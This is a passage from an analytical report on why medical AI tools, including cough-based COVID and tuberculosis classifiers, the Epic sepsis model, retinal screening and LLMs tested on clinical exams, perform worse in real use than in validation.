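Two other demanding tests had failed to reveal the problem. The ordinary test set, which gave the 0.800, covered places, ethnic groups and first languages that the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data. A set of people who joined after the training period ended gave 0.818. But the volunteers in both sets had come through the same two recruitment routes as before, so symptoms still predicted infection.

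Matching removes some useful information, because COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats. The 0.619 measures what sound reveals beyond the matched characteristics, not accuracy in ordinary use. To estimate that accuracy, Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set with a realistic mix of ages and symptoms. If 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the AUC was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for a simple model using reported symptoms and personal details, and 0.787 for the two combined. Adding audio therefore improved the symptom model slightly. When the researchers weighed infections prevented against needless isolation, the combined model was better than the symptom model under some assumptions and worse under others.

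The symptom model also scored higher than two audio models using coughs on the data of Han and colleagues, who had balanced age and gender but not symptoms. The symptom model scored 0.81, and the audio models scored 0.68 and 0.66.

Even the remaining AUC of 0.619 may not come from the virus. In an exploratory check, Coppock and colleagues replaced the sound features of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed anything unique to COVID-19, but a simpler model's AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Background noise or unreported symptoms might explain why it stayed above chance. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

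### Tuberculosis coughs across datasets

Cough models for tuberculosis have more recently shown the same problem. In the CODA TB DREAM Challenge, a public competition, teams developed eleven models on coughs from 2,143 adults in seven countries, with AUCs of 0.689 to 0.743 on the competition's own data. *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) reports that the AUCs fell to between 0.480 and 0.615 when the models were tested on 303 adults in Lima, Peru.

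Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*. They trained models on each of three public datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets were a subset of the CODA competition's recordings (those from Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania), a collection from Nairobi, and one from Zambia. They split the data by patient and tried both neural networks and simpler methods. The best AUC for a model trained and tested on the same dataset was 0.755, in Zambia. Zhang and colleagues consider even this an upper bound, because they chose the model's design partly on the same scores.

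The Zambian model scored 0.74 on coughs that patients in Nairobi produced on request, 0.63 on their spontaneous coughs and 0.58 on the CODA recordings. Neural networks trained on the Nairobi or CODA data scored below 0.6 on every other dataset. The failure was therefore common but not universal, and the 0.74 is a sign that coughs carry some information about tuberculosis.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much groups of recordings differed from one another, using numerical summaries from a general-purpose audio network. Recordings from different datasets hardly overlapped, and within a dataset, recordings from different devices and places often differed widely. Recordings of people with and without tuberculosis from the same dataset were often similar, so the differences between microphones and sites were larger than the difference the models were supposed to find.

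In the CODA data, each country had its own phones and its own tuberculosis rate, so a model could use the phone to estimate the rate. To test for this, the researchers closely copied the competition's winning method and looked at its predictions for people who did not have tuberculosis. The average predicted probability for these people was 12 percentage points higher for every 10-point difference in their country's tuberculosis rate. With one fixed threshold, such a model would flag almost everyone in a high-rate country and almost no one in a low-rate country. The trend is based on at most seven countries, but it is steep and the points lie close to the line.

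A more cautious version cut the increase from 12 points to about 3. It excluded sound above 8,000 Hz, removed the silence around each cough, and balanced the training data by country as well as by diagnosis. It also used a different network, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

The Zambian data made it easier to isolate the effect of the device, because researchers there had often recorded the same patients on three phones and an audio recorder at once. Models generally did worse on a device they had not been trained on. Those trained on one phone scored between 0.655 and 0.725 on the audio recorder, while the model trained on all three phones scored 0.732. Because the same patients appear on each device, the device is almost uncorrelated with tuberculosis, so a shortcut does not explain the loss. A different microphone changes the sound enough to disturb the model. Devices can therefore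 cause errors either by correlating with the diagnosis in the training data or by distorting the signal later.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on nine facts about each patient, such as age, HIV status, weight loss and night sweats. It scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on other datasets, and they conclude that recording differences matter more than population differences. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the Zambian version of this model also lost about 0.10, falling from 0.75 to 0.65 in Nairobi and 0.66 on the CODA data, so the populations clearly differed too. Population differences might also affect how people cough more than what night sweats indicate.

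### Three tests for shortcuts

Developers can check whether the inputs reveal where they came from by training a second model on the same images or sounds to predict the hospital, device or country. If it does no better than chance, the pneumonia model probably can't use that cue either. High accuracy shows that the cue is available, but not that the pneumonia model uses it. A cue does harm only if it also predicts the disease. In Zech and colleagues' artificial dataset with 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the films came from the same two places as before and must have been just as easy to tell apart, yet the internal score matched the score in Indiana.

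This test can also miss cues that nobody recorded. A developer who labels films by hospital will not find out that the emergency department uses a different machine. It also helps to compare predictions across sites among people without the disease, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the predictions rise with the local disease rate, the model is probably using the site. However, people without tuberculosis might also differ between countries, for example in how many have lungs scarred by an earlier infection.

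**Scoring the model on a matched test set** shows how much of its accuracy remains once the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. This works only for cues that someone has measured, and only as precisely as they measured them. Two people who both answered "yes" to having a cough may cough very differently, and an audio model can detect the difference. Matching also discards patients. Coppock and colleagues were left with 907 infected people, compared with 3,820 in the ordinary test set. If all the diseased patients come from one hospital and all the others from another, matching by hospital is impossible.

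A low score after matching can make a model look worse than it is, because matching on something the disease causes removes real information. A pneumonia model tested only on children with the same fever, breathing rate and wheeze would score poorly even if it had learned exactly those signs.

**Developers can compare their model with one given only the suspected cue.** If their model does little better, it may have learned little else. The hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 by itself, and a single question about symptoms scored 0.85. For the adult version of ResAppDx, the question about acute cough performed almost as well as the app.

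A model that scores higher than the cue alone may still rely on it. Zech and colleagues' pooled network scored 0.07 higher than the hospital's rate on the pooled test set, yet most of its apparent advantage came from the hospital. A poor score for one cue also doesn't rule out that the model combines several weak cues. It is more informative to add the model's output to the cue and measure how much the score improves, as Coppock and colleagues did with symptoms, or to score the model separately within each hospital.

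All three tests and even external validation can miss some shortcuts, because these shortcuts exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In the NIH collection, many films labelled as pneumothorax show the tube. A model that detects tubes would do well wherever doctors treat the condition with one, but it could miss untreated patients who have just arrived in an emergency department, for whom a diagnosis matters most. To discover this, someone has to suspect that the model relies on the tube, mark which films show one, and score the model on the films that don't.

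### When a model may use the cue

A cue can be useful without being a sign of the disease. Doctors routinely use age, season and local disease rates. A cue helps the person using a model only if it relates to the disease in the same way when the model is used as it did in the data, and if it adds to what that person already knows.

The chest tube is a poor cue because it appears after the diagnosis and any doctor can see it. A portable X-ray is a less clear case. It may predict pneumonia in many hospitals, because staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move, but the doctor who ordered it already knows how ill the patient is. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on it might work at new hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

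Local prevalence can legitimately affect a prediction, as the previous section's correction shows and Zhang and colleagues accept. But the clinic should enter prevalence as a number it can check and change. If the model infers prevalence from the microphone, its predictions will be wrong when the clinic buys new phones or an outbreak ends. The correction will also count prevalence twice. Suppose a model trained on data with 20% prevalence recognises a clinic's phones and gives each patient there a 30% probability, the clinic's true rate. Correcting for the change in prevalence from 20% to 30% would raise this probability to 42%.

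Symptoms are also legitimate inputs, and asking about them is usually simpler than inferring them from sound. Coppock and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as monitoring people who are not present to answer questions or who have a reason to answer falsely.

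## Recording conditions, reference diagnoses and workflow

A model that relies on genuine signs of a disease may still do badly in a clinic that sees exactly the patients the model's developers had in mind. Staff may record patients differently, doctors may define the disease differently, or the model's result may lead to no action. A held-out test set usually shares the training data's recording routine and definitions, so testing on it doesn't reveal these differences either.

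### Devices, noise and other people's coughs

An unfamiliar recording device can cause errors even when a model does not use the device as a shortcut, as happened with the tuberculosis models. The first American trial of ResAppDx had a more basic fault. Many recordings included a second person's cough, so the app may have analysed a parent's cough instead of the child's.

Such mix-ups would have to affect about 65% of recordings to explain the whole drop in ResAppDx's accuracy for pneumonia between Perth and the 2018 US trial. This estimate assumes that the affected recordings contain no information about the child and that the app's results for them are random. If a test's results are random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, however often it gives a positive result. ResAppDx exceeded that total by 72 points in Perth and by 25 points in the US trial, and the excess shrinks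 in proportion to the share of recordings that contain no information.

That is unlikely in the 2018 trial, because staff were told to start again if someone else coughed, and the published accuracy already excludes children without analysable coughs. A slight distortion of every recording could also have lowered accuracy, but the phone is an unlikely cause, because Moschovis and colleagues used iPhones, as the Perth researchers had.

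### Treatment before the recording

BiotechDispatch reported that staff in the 2017 trial also treated many children before recording them. A reference diagnosis normally covers the whole visit, so a child may still count as having asthma after an inhaler has cleared the wheeze. A negative result from the app then counts as a miss.

In the preliminary results, the app agreed with only 36% of the asthma diagnoses, compared with 97% in Perth. If it missed every treated child but still detected 97% of the untreated ones, staff would have had to treat 63% of the children with asthma before recording them. This is possible in an emergency department, where a wheezing child gets an inhaler quickly. Early treatment is a weaker explanation for the poor pneumonia results, because antibiotics take much longer than an inhaler to change how a child sounds.

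The Perth researchers left such children out of the asthma analysis, which makes sense for testing whether a cough reveals active wheezing. But a clinic that treats children before recording their coughs will see many of them, and the 97% does not apply to them.

### Recordings that the software cannot use

In the 2018 trial, 217 of the 1,468 children had no analysable cough, so the published sensitivity of 63% covers only the other 1,251. If children with pneumonia were excluded at the same rate as everyone else, the app detected 63% of the 85% who were analysed, or about 54% of all pneumonia cases in the trial.

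What happens to the remaining children depends on the clinic. The table assumes that children with and without pneumonia were equally likely to have an unusable recording.

| Children without a result | Pneumonia cases flagged or X-rayed | Children without pneumonia spared an X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published figures | 63% | 62% |
| Treated as if the app had cleared them | 54% | 68% |
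| All sent for an X-ray | 68% | 53% |

The assumption of equal loss may be wrong in either direction. Children with pneumonia may cough more readily, which would make five usable coughs easier to collect, or they may be too breathless to cooperate. The app detected 58% of all cases if these children dropped out at half the average rate, and 44% if they dropped out at twice that rate.

Leaving out unusable recordings is honest, since the software gave no answer to score, but it makes two products hard to compare. A program that rejects every doubtful recording can have a higher reported sensitivity than one that analyses them all, yet detect fewer people with the disease. A clinic therefore needs the rejection rate as well as the accuracy, preferably with separate rejection rates for people with and without the disease.

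### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, had similar trouble with photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In the existing routine, a nurse looked at each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they assessed the photographs, so software that could give a reliable answer on the spot would clearly be useful.

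NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes what the researchers found during eight months of regular visits. Poor lighting produced photographs the system could not grade, which frustrated the nurses. Bad internet connections delayed screening, and some patients had to come back another day. There were also concerns about how much time, money and travel the new process might require of patients.

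Rejecting a dim photograph is safer than guessing, but someone still has to examine the patient. If the clinic sends the patient to a distant hospital, a rejection is about as bad as a false alarm. The connection problems can force a patient to leave without a result, but they would not lower measured accuracy, because the software grades a photograph equally well however long it takes to arrive.

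Some later evidence suggests that such systems can stay accurate in use. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a deployment study, says the study's data support the robustness of its retinal-screening system. The researchers scored the system against a panel of three American retina specialists. The commentary places more value on what the study showed about the delivery of care. It also raises unanswered questions about the practical advantages of AI, such as whether patients are more likely to follow up a referral they get immediately.

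### Two definitions of pneumonia

The Perth and US studies may have defined pneumonia differently, and an invented example shows how this can affect an app's measured accuracy. The app assesses 200 children once, and two panels then diagnose the same children. Panel A requires abnormal signs in one area of the lung and does not diagnose pneumonia when a wheezing illness explains the symptoms. Panel B diagnoses pneumonia whenever the X-ray shows a dense patch.

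| | Children | App flags | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in one area, patch on X-ray | 15 | 13 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Signs in one area, clear X-ray | 5 | 4 | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Wheezing illness, patch on X-ray | 15 | 5 | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| None of these | 165 | 25 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |

According to Panel A, 20 children have pneumonia and the app flagged 17 of them, a sensitivity of 85%. According to Panel B, 30 have it and the app flagged 18, a sensitivity of 60%. Specificity is 83% with either panel. The panels define pneumonia differently, and neither has made a mistake. The better definition is the one that fits the decision the app is supposed to inform, such as which children need antibiotics.

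The app flags the same 47 children whichever panel judges them, so it is possible to check how much a change of definition can explain. ResAppDx flagged about 22% of the children in Perth for pneumonia and, judging by the trial's figures, about 40% in the 2018 US trial. Suppose the American panel had judged the Perth children and found pneumonia in 8% of them. Even if none of the flagged children had it, specificity would have been about 76%. Specificity in the US trial was 62%, so the change of definition cannot explain the whole fall in specificity, though it could explain the fall in sensitivity.

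### The Epic sepsis model

Disagreement over definitions has had larger consequences in detecting sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers infer who had it from records of organ function, laboratory cultures and antibiotics.

In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score throughout the stay. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.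 About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to differing definitions of sepsis. He explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

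Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is not a strong objection, because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and AUC does not depend on the threshold. As far as Hellmeier and colleagues know, hospitals could also adjust little besides the threshold at the time.

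Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics and might otherwise have been missed. That would be a real benefit, but staff would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 hospitalisations for each of these patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and the surrounding region, judging the same scores by three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 by the definition that Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 by Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, and 0.85 by the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the definitions.

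The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times, which changes how long the model has to raise its score. Median onset was 5.8 hours after arrival by the Medicare definition, 4.1 by Sepsis-3 and 1.7 by the CDC's. The AUC was higher for definitions that put onset later, though three definitions are too few to establish a pattern.

Dutta and colleagues cite a study of the first version by Cull and colleagues, which judged the model by diagnostic codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. This suggests that Epic's figure was attainable with a definition like Epic's, but the hospitals differed from Michigan's, so the study does not prove that using codes made the difference.

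### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

A sepsis alert has little value if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested Epic's first model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations with three cutoff times. They used each patient's highest score before the cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
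|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The first model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. This is another form of leakage, and splitting the data by patient does not prevent it.

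The fall to 0.47 may partly come from the method. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and the untreated ones kept accumulating scores until discharge. The highest of several hundred scores tends to exceed the highest of a dozen, so sepsis patients are at a disadvantage in the ranking. Kamran and colleagues recognised that an early cutoff leaves the model with less data. Even so, a hospital that saw only the 0.87 could not have known how much of it came from alerts for sepsis that doctors already knew about.

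### The second version of Epic's model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had all done this local training. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own validation and 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same four systems. It fell slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

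This result is much better, but it also depends on which patients the researchers counted. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the health system. The researchers set the alert threshold to detect 60% of the remaining cases, or 42% to 54% of all cases. Excluding these patients may matter less than it appears to, because the researchers' definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so many of the patients' doctors probably suspected an infection already.

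The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. PPV ranged from 13% to 26%. The Cleveland hospital had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a PPV of only 20%. The Oregon hospital had a lower AUC, 0.85, but a PPV of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

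TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of external validations in which Epic's sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies tested first-generation models. Poor results from the first version still matter, because more than 100 organisations were using it in August 2025, according to Epic.

### Change over time

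A model can also become less reliable at a hospital where it once worked. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first model around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

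Part of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients and reduced their number from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from only 14% of those who remained. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, must have another cause, since the daily number of alerts grew by 43%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and it may not have suited patients with a virus.

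Most changes are slower. Guan and colleagues describe a study of models that predicted deaths in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, and then their performance gradually declined. In another study, seven models of acute kidney injury kept ranking patients about equally well for nine years while their probabilities became less accurate, which a hospital that checked only AUC would have missed.

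### What staff do with the result

A correct alert helps only if it arrives in time and someone responds. EHRIntelligence reports that, in a study of Epic's first model, clinicians acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher, more accurate thresholds.

False alarms also take up staff time. Wong and colleagues calculated in their 2026 study that a hospital using the second version would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

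Inaccurate alerts may still be useful. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of alert systems in general, found that the risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals used them (95% interval 9% to 29%). A hospital that introduces an alert may also train its staff and speed up its antibiotic orders, so the software may account for only part of the difference. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the introduction of Epic's first model. Dutta and colleagues warn that doctors who were watching more closely for sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

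Staff responses to alerts can also change the measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help meet the definition it is judged by. But an alert may count as a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage. The four health systems in the 2026 validation were already using the new alerts during the study, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. Their AUC of 0.89 under the same definition makes it less likely that staff responses explain the good results elsewhere.

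### Which of these failures better training data could prevent

Better training data would help most with differences between devices and with noise. If developers record coughs on many phones and in noisy rooms, or photograph eyes in dim clinics, the model may learn to cope with those conditions. Training data can't help when the input lacks the information the model needs, as when a photograph is black or a recording meant to detect a child's pneumonia captures the father's cough instead.

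A model trained on recordings of treated children could similarly learn whatever signs remain after treatment, especially if staff also enter when the child last used an inhaler. If the inhaler removes every sign, the recording has to be made before the child uses it. For a model that takes its inputs from hospital records, more data would strengthen the link it learns between antibiotics and sepsis, so developers have to decide which inputs to allow and from what times.

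More data would not resolve a difference in diagnostic definitions either. Training on another 10,000 children diagnosed by the Perth panel would make a model better at reproducing that panel's diagnoses, but an American panel could still disagree with them. New labels for the existing children would help more. Data collected before 2020 could not have included COVID-19 patients, which is why hospitals have to keep monitoring a model after they start using it. Training data affects how staff respond only indirectly, by reducing false alarms or making alerts earlier.

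Epic's second version improved on the first, but Epic had changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis it was trained on, and hospitals had added their own data. The 2026 validation did not test the new model without local training, so its results don't show how much the local data contributed. Even with these changes, at least 74% of the encounters the model flagged at 60% sensitivity were false alarms.

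## Language models: examination questions and real consultations

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Researchers often measure an LLM's medical ability with examination questions. Answering these is a different task from advising a patient, whereas the cough and sepsis models did the same task in testing as in use, scoring a recording or a hospital record. A high examination score may therefore not carry over to advising patients, even if the questions cover a representative mix of patients and diseases.

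### What an examination question supplies

Researchers in Marburg and Giessen gave the same 15 multiple-choice questions on acute kidney injury to 13 LLMs and to 123 doctors and medical students at a German medical congress. The models averaged 13.5 correct answers and the people 7.3, according to Xinhua's *Why can't AI serve as qualified doctors despite high test scores?* (2026), so the models were much better at recalling facts.

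Whoever writes an examination question has already done much of a doctor's work by choosing the facts that matter and listing the possible answers. A question might describe a six-year-old boy with three days of fever, fast breathing and crackles over the lower right lung. Most medical students would answer "pneumonia". The boy's mother might instead type, "My son's cough won't go away, what can I give him?" To reach the same answer, a chatbot has to ask how fast he is breathing, and she has to count his breaths correctly. The chatbot also has to manage without the crackles, because nobody at home can listen for them.

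If one fact decides the case, accuracy in a consultation is again a weighted average:

accuracy = P(fact obtained) × accuracy with it + P(fact not obtained) × accuracy without it

A hypothetical chatbot is right 95% of the time when it has the fact it needs and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it obtains that fact in half of its consultations, it is right in 67.5% of them. An examination measures only the 95% accuracy because its questions supply the fact.

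Scores can differ between formats even when every question is written. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared LLMs with physicians on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on questions that asked them to match items. On vignettes, which are short written cases, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. The vignettes supplied the facts, so this gap comes from combining them. Having to elicit the facts from a patient could lower accuracy further.

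### Twenty-nine cases released in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) followed the order of a real consultation more closely in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 LLMs on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed each case in steps. After the first facts, each model had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. The researchers then asked which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to treat it.

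The questions allowed several correct answers. Rao and colleagues counted a model's response as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Failure rates often exceeded 80% for the differential diagnosis but were below 40% for the final diagnosis (HealthDay, 2026).

The all-or-nothing rule accounts for much of the 80% failure rate, because a small difference in accuracy per option can produce a large difference in how often a model fails the whole question. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has ten options and a model judges each one independently. If it is right 85% of the time on each option, it gets all ten right only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). At 95% per option, it gets all ten right 60% of the time.

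The study's own summary score confirms that the models' lists were often partly right. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a five-sided chart and divided its area by that of a perfect chart. With accuracies a₁ to a₅, in order around the chart, this works out as:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Xinhua reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis. Yet Grok 4 scored 0.78, the highest score highlighted in the study. With 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis and perfect results on everything else, it would have scored only 0.68. To reach 0.78, it needed at least 45%. The two figures are consistent only if the accuracies include credit for partly correct lists of possible diagnoses. The same difference in counting probably explains why Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study,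 announced that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

Missing one dangerous condition can matter a great deal, so a strict rule is defensible. But the rule treats a list that omits a heart attack the same as one that adds an unlikely infection. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle too early on a single answer, but the failure rate alone is not enough evidence for that. They also did not test any doctors, so it is unknown how often a doctor would have produced the complete list.

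The vignettes are public, so some models may have been trained on them, a form of leakage that would make the scores too high. On the other hand, the researchers probably made the scores too low by turning off web search and leaving optional reasoning modes off. In a reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Models optimised for reasoning still averaged 0.76 on the summary score, against 0.67 for the rest.

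The newest models in the study included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the oldest included Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The results cover models available by the end of 2025, in a restricted form, and are weak evidence about later models. Scores on this kind of test have been rising. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, reported that ChatGPT got 71.7% of answers right on 36 vignettes from the same manual. In the newer study, overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, though the set of cases had changed. Differential diagnosis was the weakest stage in both studies.

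### When someone has to elicit the facts

The models in that study received the facts in stages but never had to ask for them, as some newer benchmarks require. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used three such benchmarks, in which an LLM plays the doctor and a simulator plays the patient. The simulator answers only from the background in a patient's record, such as the main complaint, the history of the illness and current medicines. The doctor model has to ask about these and request examinations, laboratory tests and scans. The researchers tried different doctor models on 274 cases, including the recent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and compared the evidence each collected.

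A simulated consultation tests whether a model asks good questions, which an examination can't do. But the simulated patient's history comes from notes that a clinician wrote after asking such questions. A real patient may not think breathlessness on the stairs is worth mentioning, or may say "dizzy" when they mean faint.

Tests of consumer chatbots often leave out the patient. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That is worrying, but the test measured only the chatbots' answers, and a patient might ignore a bad answer or misunderstand a good one.

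In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in no more than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

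People using the models were about 60 percentage points less accurate at naming the condition than the models were alone. They may leave out symptoms or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on them. The participants were acting out a scenario, though. People who are ill can feel their symptoms, which might help, but they may also be frightened or confused. All three models are now old, and a newer chatbot that asks more questions might reduce the gap, but we can't tell from its examination score whether it does.

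A chatbot can also give unsuitable advice even when it has every symptom right. Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues described such contextual errors in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. These answers look plausible but miss something critical about the patient or the situation. For example, advice to get a CT scan today may be correct in a large city hospital but useless in a village clinic a day's journey from the nearest scanner. An examination rarely exposes such errors, because its author decides what setting each question assumes and marks the answers accordingly.

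### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, had to adjust an LLM tool called AI Consult to suit its clinics. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. In early tests, the tool interrupted them too often about missing parts of a patient's history. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the omissions were real, but acting on every alert would have required too big a change in how the clinics recorded histories. Penda therefore relaxed the threshold for these alerts. It also added Kenyan guidelines and details of its clinics to the model's instructions.

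*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that in the first version, clinicians pressed a button and chose one of four kinds of feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important field and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, so that clinicians would get advice before the patient left.

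This arrangement avoids some of the difficulty the public has with chatbots. A trained person questions and examines the patient, and the model checks the notes for gaps.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the second version of the tool and others didn't. Independent physicians then checked the notes from a sample of visits for errors. The last column below gives the error rates without the tool, inferred from the published figures.

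| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

History-taking, the part of a consultation that examination questions leave out, had the largest relative improvement. However, the physicians judged only the notes, without seeing the patients. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would be rated worse than one whom the tool reminded to record it, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reductions were larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment, which is a reason to be careful with studies in which one LLM grades another's work.

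At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

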